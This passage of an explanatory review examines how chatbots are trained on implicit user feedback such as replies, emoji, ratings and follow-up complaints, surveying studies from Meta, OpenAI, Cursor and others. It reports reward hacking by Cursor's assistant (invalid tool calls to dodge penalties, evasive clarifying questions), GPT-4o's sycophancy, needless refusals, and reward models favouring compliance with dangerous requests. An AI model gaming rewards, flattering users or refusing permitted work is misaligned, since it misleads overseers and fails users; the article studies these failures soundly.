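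Only 334,319 of the million conversations had a follow-up message. In these, Mixtral found 173,859 pieces of feedback, about 15 negative for each positive. At 43% precision, about 75,000 of these would be genuine. Users have more reason to correct a chatbot than to thank it, because a correction helps them get what they want, so the ratio does not mean that they disliked nearly every answer.

### Innocent explanations

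Each sign of dissatisfaction can also come from a satisfied user. The table adds regenerating an answer and leaving, two signs that involve no message.

| What the user does | Cases among the 101 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---:|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | The user is refining the task |
| Asks for clarification | 24 | A good answer raised a new question |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 | The user is adding a detail they had left out |
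| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 | The user is mistaken, or is testing the chatbot |
| Regenerates the answer | – | The user wants a second version to compare |
| Leaves | – | The user has what they needed |

The remaining nine cases were praise.

Rephrasing is often a normal part of how people work rather than a sign of dissatisfaction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 11,579 programming sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests along the way. Even a correction may not signal dissatisfaction. One Japanese user in Saito and colleagues' data told the chatbot that it had the wrong television programme, but did not report being dissatisfied.

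Requests for clarification are harder to classify. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a chatbot explained how it worked and invited questions, and the user asked whether they could make it on their own computer. Mixtral classified this as a complaint about missing information, whereas the researcher had classified it as a new request. Ignoring all such questions would also be a mistake. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (2023) reports that people often give each other negative feedback by asking for clarification.

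The regenerate button produces another answer to the same request. A user who presses it after a factual error probably wants a replacement, but one who presses it after a poem may like the first version and want others to choose from. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) suggests that frequent regeneration may be a sign of struggle, which researchers could test.

A user who leaves a chatbot may be satisfied or may have given up, just like a user who leaves a search page without clicking. The length of the conversation does not reliably show which. In Nam and colleagues' study of a coding assistant at Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. But *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in a comparison of two versions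 of another coding assistant. Users sent 32% fewer messages to the version they rated lower, apparently because they gave up sooner.

### Keeping, editing and deleting code

Developers who use coding assistants give further evidence when they keep some of the code and change or delete the rest. For software that completes a line as the developer types, companies often measure how many suggestions people accept. Nam and colleagues point out that this measure does not work for conversational assistants, whose users may have nothing to accept.

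*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead compared what assistants wrote with what developers committed (saved to the project's history). Its dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Developers committed about 59% of the assistants' code and deleted most of the rest. A deletion may mean the code was bad, but developers also delete code after trying out an idea or changing their plans.

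When developers keep an assistant's code, that is also weak evidence that they approve of it. When the assistant wrote nearly everything, 65% of its code survived, compared with 56% when developer and assistant shared the writing. Yet commits written almost entirely by the assistant introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for shared work. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny. If so, a reward model trained on survival would reward flaws that developers hadn't noticed.

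Objections are also common in work that goes well. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, pushed back after about 46% of prompts. But when a language model rated the success of every session in the dataset, it gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100. An objection is therefore better evidence about the last step than about the whole session.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) gives a language model detailed rules for recognising pushback. A question that casts doubt on one of the assistant's choices counts, but a user who gives the next step after the assistant has finished, or adds information the assistant could not have had, is not pushing back. The model must judge by what the assistant had just done, "not from the tone alone".

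### Labelling every message

Don-Yehiya and colleagues marked only the messages that contained feedback, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 conversations from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, which gave users free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

Two of the researchers labelled about half the conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on the detailed categories. This is substantial agreement, but they still disagreed fairly often about the type of complaint.

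| User's message | LMSYS: contained feedback | WildChat: contained feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Almost all of this feedback was negative. The LMSYS rates overstate how often users give feedback in ordinary conversations, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat sample was random but small. The categories are also broad, so someone who spends ten messages polishing an essay may be counted as giving negative feedback ten times, even if they are delighted with the result.

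Liu and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could reproduce their labels. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it recognised 69% of cases. On the full conversations, it missed almost two thirds of the feedback (recall was 35.9%), and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none (precision was 61.1%). Flagging every message would have been at least as precise, since most of them contained feedback. Newer models may do better, but a designer would have to check this on complete conversations, because the task looked much easier on the excerpts.

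### Praise for complying

Liu and colleagues used their detector to collect 1,000 user prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each dataset. In both datasets, software rated the prompts followed by praise as slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing an improper request.

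The quality of the praised prompts also differed between the two datasets. In WildChat, they were the best written on average, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to difficult, specific requests. In LMSYS, they were the worst written on average, and many came from users trying to get past the chatbot's safety rules, who used praise to encourage it to go further.

A system that learned to repeat praised answers could learn to comply with harmful requests, unless its designer judged separately whether the chatbot should have answered them.

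### Training on the content of complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three language models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the originals' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had no training in conversation, so almost any chat data might have helped. In a test with GPT-4 as judge, the largest model won 78% of comparisons after training on praised answers and 75% after training on the same number of random ones, so most of the improvement came from training on conversations of any kind. Adding complaints as examples to avoid raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

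Users' complaints also include information about what to change, which Liu and colleagues tried to use. For conversations with a complaint, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the request before the complaint. They gave it only that request in one version, and added the rejected answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests. For comparison, they did the same with random conversations, and also tried KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely.

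GPT-4 scored the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
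| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst scores for new answers on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. With LMSYS data, showing the complaint helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Random conversations did as well as or better than conversations with complaints on WildBench, so selecting requests by complaint did not find the most useful ones to train on.

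The Apple Watch example suggests why. The user's first message did not ask for a short biography, so a model that learns to answer it with one is learning to guess a wish the user had not yet expressed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may hurt performance on WildBench because its requests already state clearly what the user wants. The detector also probably mislabelled some messages as complaints, which would add noise to the training data.

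### Comparing detectors with users' own ratings

A language model can usually distinguish a thank-you from a complaint, whereas a click counter gives both the same label. Identifying complaints would supply the category that ImplicitRM lacks, a recorded action that means disapproval. It is harder to decide whether a message reacts to the answer at all and, if so, whether the user was unhappy. Only the user can confirm that, so the most informative studies compare detectors' output with users' own ratings.

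Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of messages from 372 developers at Google. About 8% of messages were positive or negative, but developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in only 0.6% of cases. At first the model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had it separate out the developer's own words and rate only those. The ratings were significantly associated with the thumbs feedback, but only 32 messages had both a thumb and a non-neutral rating. The model's ratings matched the researchers' own labels for 75% of a hand-labelled sample.

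Chen and colleagues asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding assistant, to rate the assistant from one to five stars each time it stopped work. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total. Language models that read whole sessions predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23, and their predictions were generally lower than the users' ratings. A statistical model that combined signs such as the user's sentiment and whether the assistant uploaded code at the end reached a correlation of 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings.

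Saito and colleagues used conversations from *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023), in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that disappointed them. Detectors had to identify the user messages that followed such answers, which made up 17.8% of the 824 English messages. The score averages a detector's precision over different levels of strictness, so random guessing would score about 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, and the best detector scored about 33%.

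More context did not always help. GPT-5.1's score fell to about 20% when its input also included the chatbot's previous answer. In one case, a satisfied user moved on to another piece of code, and the model apparently classified the change of subject as dissatisfaction.

Detectors of dissatisfaction lack, among other things, information about the user. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, collected scores from 90 people for 6,474 chatbot answers about tasks such as planning a trip. Their detectors judged the chatbot's answer rather than the user's next message. Scores from general-purpose language models correlated with the users' own at 0.13 to 0.21. A model that also had a summary of each user's past ratings and requirements reached 0.36. Simply reusing a score the same person had given earlier reached 0.33, so much of the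 gain may come from knowing whether someone is a generous or a harsh rater.

Many studies instead check detectors against outside readers. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), manual reviews agreed with a language model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. This is limited evidence that the scores are accurate, because the reviewers and the model relied on the same text and neither had direct access to what the user thought. Readers also sometimes disagree with each other. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and academics, classified the quality of interactions. A commentary with the same title reports that human annotators' agreement on this question had a kappa of only 0.13.

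Weak detectors can be useful for comparing large groups, where individual errors may cancel out. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both with their classifier and in direct user feedback, according to an extract in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*. A reward model needs a more accurate detector because it has to score single answers.

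### What the text leaves out

Users sometimes express disapproval sarcastically, in words of praise. If a user writes "brilliant, now it crashes even faster", a language model that has information about what the code was supposed to do can probably detect the sarcasm. A sarcastic "great, thanks" after a useless answer is much harder to detect, because a satisfied user could have typed the same words.

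Polite users unintentionally cause a similar problem. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) presents a detector that treats "thank you" as one of its strongest signs of satisfaction. In one example, an assistant says the requested dates are unavailable, and the customer declines to try others and says thank you. The detector classes this customer as satisfied. That may be right, but people also say thank you out of politeness when they haven't been helped.

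Other users are satisfied only because they have not noticed a mistake. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure invisible if the user does not react to it, and notes that some users even thank the chatbot for a wrong answer. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least experienced users, compared with 22.1% among highly experienced ones. If each group met 100 failures, the least experienced users would react to about 14 and the highly experienced users to about 78. A system that counted complaints would therefore record more than five times as many failures for the highly experienced group.

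Two thirds of the LMSYS conversations and about a third of those at Google had no message after the first answer, so even a good language model would have no reaction to interpret. Designers also cannot safely assume that these silent users resemble the others. Chen and colleagues found similar failures and sentiment in rated and unrated sessions, but users who gave ratings had also written more messages.

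Signs of dissatisfaction may also differ between languages and cultures. In English, one of Saito and colleagues' detectors improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it could compare a message with the same user's previous one, because some dissatisfied users changed their style. The comparison made little difference in Polish or Japanese. One dissatisfied Polish user sent almost the same request again, which a detector looking for changes would miss. Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers may express dissatisfaction less openly, but they had only 26 Japanese conversations and 20 Polish ones, too few to separate culture from chance. They also could not train the detector on these languages as they had in English. Until larger studies exist, a company that tests its detector only in English will not know whether few complaints in another language mean that users are satisfied.

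## What happened when chatbots were trained on user behaviour

Developers have trained chatbots on replies, emoji, ratings and follow-up messages. Their choice of signal affected how the chatbots behaved, sometimes in ways that users' reactions did not reveal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) offers the most direct comparison. In it, Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested several signals on the same conversations. Irvine and colleagues had optimised a chatbot for engagement earlier that year, but Pang's team also measured each signal's side effects.

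### Rewarding any reply

The conversations came from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released for casual conversation. The data contained 3.1 million chatbot messages and as many user messages, from August 2022 to January 2023. For each signal, the researchers labelled a chatbot message good or bad according to what the user did next. Under the simplest signal, a message was good if the user replied at all. Other signals required a reply of at least 20 words, or a joyful reply of at least five words. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the label from the message and the conversation before it.

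Pang and colleagues used a method called reranking, which did not require retraining BlenderBot. BlenderBot generated 20 candidate responses at each point, and the researchers used the one that the reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these responses with BlenderBot's usual ones. GPT-3.5 labelled whether responses were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

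| What the reward model predicted | Preference over usual responses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (usual responses) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply of five words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The preference column gives the percentage of comparisons the new responses won minus the percentage they lost. Rewarding any user reply made the responses more controversial but no more popular. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen messages may have provoked users into answering, which would be an example of the confrontation effect in a chatbot.

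Each percentage is based on only 200 responses. The number of unfriendly responses rose from 18 to 25 under the any-reply signal, which could easily be chance. The rise in controversial responses from 34 to 49 is stronger evidence, as is the fall to 17 when the reward model predicted joyful replies.

Treating long user replies as a sign of a good response produced the chatbot responses that crowdworkers liked most, even though more of them were unfriendly. The crowdworkers had instructions to favour sensible, engaging and friendly responses, but they judged only the next message in a conversation and may have found a provocative one engaging. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a long reply could be a tirade against the chatbot.

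One remedy is to penalise messages that make users angry. Pang and colleagues tried to predict whether the user's next reply would express anger or disgust, but reached only about 55% accuracy, so they dropped the signal. Their predictor of joyful replies was only 67.5% accurate, yet using it halved the controversial responses. Today's language models might predict anger better, but Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's indignation about an injustice.

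### Hearts and needless farewells

Meta's later work used the heart emoji as a signal. Han and colleagues chose it because its meaning was clearer, it was common enough to collect, and it was related to whether people kept using the chatbot. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a higher rate of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so people who already liked chatbots may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

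Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so the 100,000 hearts in the training set correspond to roughly 100 million messages. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, then tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
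|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The increase is statistically significant, but well over 99% of responses received no heart in any version, so the test is weak evidence of how most users felt. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

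The farewells came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training on hearts made farewells more likely, even when the user had not finished. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. The hearts were probably sincere, but many may have been thanks for the whole conversation, and the reward model credited them to the last message.

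The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these examples, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to separate what users prefer from how likely they are to act on it. That would not solve this problem, because many users do dislike refusals.

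Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. But even a model that predicts hearts this well for ordinary chatbots can be a poor training target, because training can produce responses that those chatbots rarely gave, such as a goodbye in answer to a greeting.

Another Meta team met similar problems with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained models to predict several user signals, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases in these models:

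- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- Users rarely rewarded an early clarifying question but did reward the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the models could score the kind of conversation instead of the response.
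- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward. They used two of them, continuing and thumbs-up, only to help choose good responses as training examples, and based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of responses.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released this way increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, which measured use but not approval. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. The exception was version 12, which reduced use per active user by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team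 now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. On 2 May, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

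It is hard to tell how much of this the thumbs data caused. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, OpenAI described its assessment as early, and it published no comparison of the model with and without the new reward. Misread anger is unlikely to be the cause, though, because a thumbs-up clearly expresses approval, even when the answer is bad for the user.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. If training on thumbs ratings makes a chatbot more flattering, and users reward flattery, then an A/B test that counts those ratings will show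 an improvement.

### Turning follow-up messages into scores

Most users never rate an answer with a heart or a thumb, but many write another message. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from such messages in WildChat. The researchers first had a language model classify 10,000 of them, and it labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. In a sample they read, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the other 14% were relevant follow-up questions.

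Because praise was rare, Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as approval. They scored explicit rejection 1, correction of an error 2, a relevant follow-up 3 and explicit satisfaction 4. They kept about 12,000 neutral messages that resembled a nearby positive one, after a check of 20 examples supported this in 18 cases, and discarded the other neutral messages. The final dataset had about 186,000 answers.

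The reward model estimates three probabilities for each answer, that its score is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them up:

R = 1 + P(score > 1) + P(score > 2) + P(score > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer gets 2.6. This scale lets the model use a rating of a single answer, whereas a comparison also requires the user's opinion of an alternative.

The decision to treat follow-up questions as approval is debatable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classed requests for clarification as complaints. Someone who asks what the third step of a recipe means may be interested or confused, and the two datasets could give that message opposite labels. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong, which should reduce mislabelling, but they did not check the labels with any users.

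Their reward model nevertheless did well on other researchers' tests, which involve picking the better of two or more answers. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the larger version was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It was also slightly ahead on a test of factual correctness, at 65.6% against 64.4%. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%.

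The researchers then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. Its average score over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when it was trained with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. So the follow-up messages in a log seem to contain useful information about the quality of answers. Some of the improvement may come from the language model that labelled the messages, since its own assessment of the answers could have influenced the labels.

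### Users who object to a proper refusal

Peng and colleagues did not want to learn from messages in which users complained after a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. They had a language model look for such cases among the negative labels, and it corrected about 572, or 0.3% of the dataset. They then measured the effect by having the smaller version of their reward model choose between a refusal and an answer.

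| Training data | Dangerous request: preferred the refusal | Harmless request: preferred the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the rescued positive messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrections, the reward model usually scored compliance with dangerous requests above refusal, and its accuracy was far below chance. With the corrections, it usually scored refusal higher, but its error rate on harmless requests rose from 3% to 28%.

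The value of the corrections depends partly on the mix of requests, though Peng and colleagues treat them as a clear success. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. At the rates in the table, the corrections would reduce mistakes on dangerous requests from about 14 to 2 and increase those on harmless ones from about 29 to 274. One dangerous answer can do far more harm than one needless refusal, and everyday requests are probably easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test. Still, a designer who looked only at the first column would miss the large increase in mistakes on harmless requests.

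The exact figures might also differ in another training run, because the balance between refusing and answering seems to depend on small details of the dataset. Removing the rescued positive messages, which the researchers had added for reasons unrelated to safety, lowered accuracy on dangerous requests by 22 points.

Somebody also has to decide which refusals were proper, because users who complain about a refusal are often right. Nie and colleagues report that the rate at which Meta's characters refused harmless requests in user conversations fell from over 20% in early versions to under 5%. A company that discarded every complaint about a refusal would lose evidence of such mistakes.

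### Learning from what the objection says

A score records how dissatisfied a user was, but not why. To keep that information, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model rewrite the disappointing answer using the user's follow-up. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried a similar idea, with mixed results.

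Jin's team also used WildChat but counted far more feedback than Peng's team did. Jin's team classed about 36% of follow-up messages as new attempts at the same request with some feedback, while Peng's team classed 17% as negative. The definitions probably explain most of the difference, because Jin's team included users who refined a request or added a clarification. The number of "objections" counted in a log can therefore double depending on the definition.

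They started from Llama-3.1-8B and used OpenAI's o3 model to compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. A second test, AlpacaEval, used standard questions.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites, objection not shown | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites, objection shown | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model try again without seeing the objection. The objection itself added about six points on real users' conversations and almost nothing on the standard questions. It may be more useful than these results show, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with Llama's. Many users were therefore complaining about an answer the model had not given.

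Quality control mattered more. Some of the feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier requests. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard poor training examples and rewrites that seemed worse than the original. The gain on users' conversations was 23.4 points with these filters and 2.5 without them. Because the reward model was a conventional one, trained on human comparisons, the method still depended on judgements from outside the log.

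In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users told the model which step of a solution was wrong, without giving the right answer. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But human annotators had already confirmed every error, so the experiment did not include users who objected to correct steps.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classifying messages altogether. Their method asks how the model's answer would have changed if it had known what the user was going to write next. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer, it compares two probabilities:

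A = log [P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(token, given the conversation alone)]

Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.4 to 0.1, then A = log 0.25 ≈ −1.4, and training makes the unwanted explanation less likely.

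An unrelated message hardly changes these probabilities. When the user followed a request for an email with a multiplication problem, A was close to zero throughout, so the model learned almost nothing from the second message. The large majority of messages aren't about the previous answer, so they have little effect on training.

The gains were modest for most models. After training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval. With randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7%, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

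The method also relies on the user being right. If a user insists that a correct answer is false and the model tends to give in, the probabilities will shift towards the false answer and training will reinforce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe responses. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that tells the model how to interpret the next message, but did not test this.

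### Training on live coding sessions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant on live sessions with developers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects developers' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

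Cursor gave a mathematical reason for the speed when it trained an earlier model that suggests code as developers type. The formula for improving the model gives an unbiased estimate only if that same model produced the suggestions. After each update, the existing reactions are to the previous model's suggestions, so the company must collect new reactions.

In an A/B test, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Edits can also stay in the code because nobody checked them, which Baumann and colleagues suspected had happened with code that assistants wrote almost alone.

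Cursor's engineers found two cases where the assistant learned to exploit a gap in the reward. In one, they initially discarded sessions in which the assistant made an invalid tool call, meaning a faulty command to read a file or run a program. Discarded sessions could not count against the assistant, so it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by treating such calls as negative examples.

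The second gap was that the assistant could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written, so it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The rate of edits fell steeply until the engineers changed the reward. Nie and colleagues had found the opposite bias at Meta, where thumbs-up data penalised clarifying questions. Neither set of rewards measured whether a question was worth asking.

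Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, but developers with work to finish notice the cheating and complain. This argument works well for failures that annoy people, but less well for flaws that people enjoy, as with GPT-4o's flattery, or don't notice, such as a security vulnerability.

Users also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can score better in an A/B test by encouraging requests that it handles well. Suppose the old version succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and users bring equal numbers of each, so the average is 65%. A new version succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and still 50% of hard ones, which would raise the average to 70% if the mix of tasks stayed the same. If users respond by taking some hard tasks elsewhere,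 so that three quarters of the remaining tasks are easy, the measured average rises to 80%, but only five of the 15 points gained come from better answers.

### Two opposite errors

A designer can misread an objection by counting it as interest, as happened with the any-reply signal for BlenderBot, or by taking every objection as proof that the answer was bad, as with refusals in WildChat. The table shows how each rule would treat four kinds of follow-up message.

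| The user | Any reply means a good answer | Any objection means a bad answer | The answer was in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a real mistake | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Complains about a needless refusal | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Complains about a proper refusal | Good | Bad | Good |
| Disputes a correct fact | Good | Bad | Good |

The first rule labels every message the same way, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a good answer, and it rewards whatever makes people respond. The second rule catches real mistakes but also penalizes the chatbot for being right when the user is wrong, so training on it would encourage the chatbot to give in.

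Counting objections as interest would mislabel all the negative messages in Peng's sample, 17% of the total, as approval. The 572 complaints about proper refusals produced far fewer wrong labels, under one in 200 of the dataset's negative labels, judging by the paper's figures. Errors this rare would probably make little difference if they were spread at random. These mattered because they all concerned the same kind of answer, and refusals have few positive labels to offset them.

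This count also leaves out the last row of the table. Peng and colleagues looked for users who were wrong about a refusal, but did not report how many were wrong about a fact. The second group could be larger, and training on its complaints would favour the kind of agreement that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update.

Designers can avoid both errors by inferring less from each message. *UPSHIFT* assumes only that users who give feedback are, on average, trying to get a next answer they would like better. This holds for a user who complains about a proper refusal, because that user would be happier with an answer. Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to address whether the chatbot should give one. Designers still have to choose how much weight each reward gets, and the heart experiment shows that putting more weight on what users like can reduce helpfulness.

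### The case for deployment data

A company that relied on paid raters to avoid these problems would miss some of what users know. A developer who runs a program can report an error that somebody reading the code would overlook, and only the person who asked for an email knows whether it suits the recipient.

Users are also more varied than raters. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise what 5,000 WildChat users seemed to want. About 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners, while 50% wanted detail and 36% wanted brevity. A small group of raters who follow the same guidelines could easily miss such differences.

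This variety improves training. Jin and colleagues found that conversations from 1,268 users produced a better chatbot than the same amount of data from only ten. Peng and colleagues found the same for reward models, which were consistently more accurate with data from ten times as many users. One unusual person's habits probably have less influence in a larger group. But variety cannot correct a mistake that most users share, such as rewarding flattery.

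Logs are also up to date. Nie and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons collected after training, and accuracy was only about 50–60%, where guessing would give 50%. One model scored 62% on a later batch of comparisons, and its successor, whose training data included that batch, scored 74%. In the next step of training, using prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones increased use per active user by 10.6%.

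In that work, trained annotators made most of the judgements about conversations taken from the logs. This keeps the scale and variety of real requests without treating a reply as approval. Paying annotators costs more than using users' reactions directly, and annotators can disagree about what makes a conversation engaging. When three of them judged the same pairs of responses, reward models agreed with a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, but with unanimous choices about 71–73% of the time.
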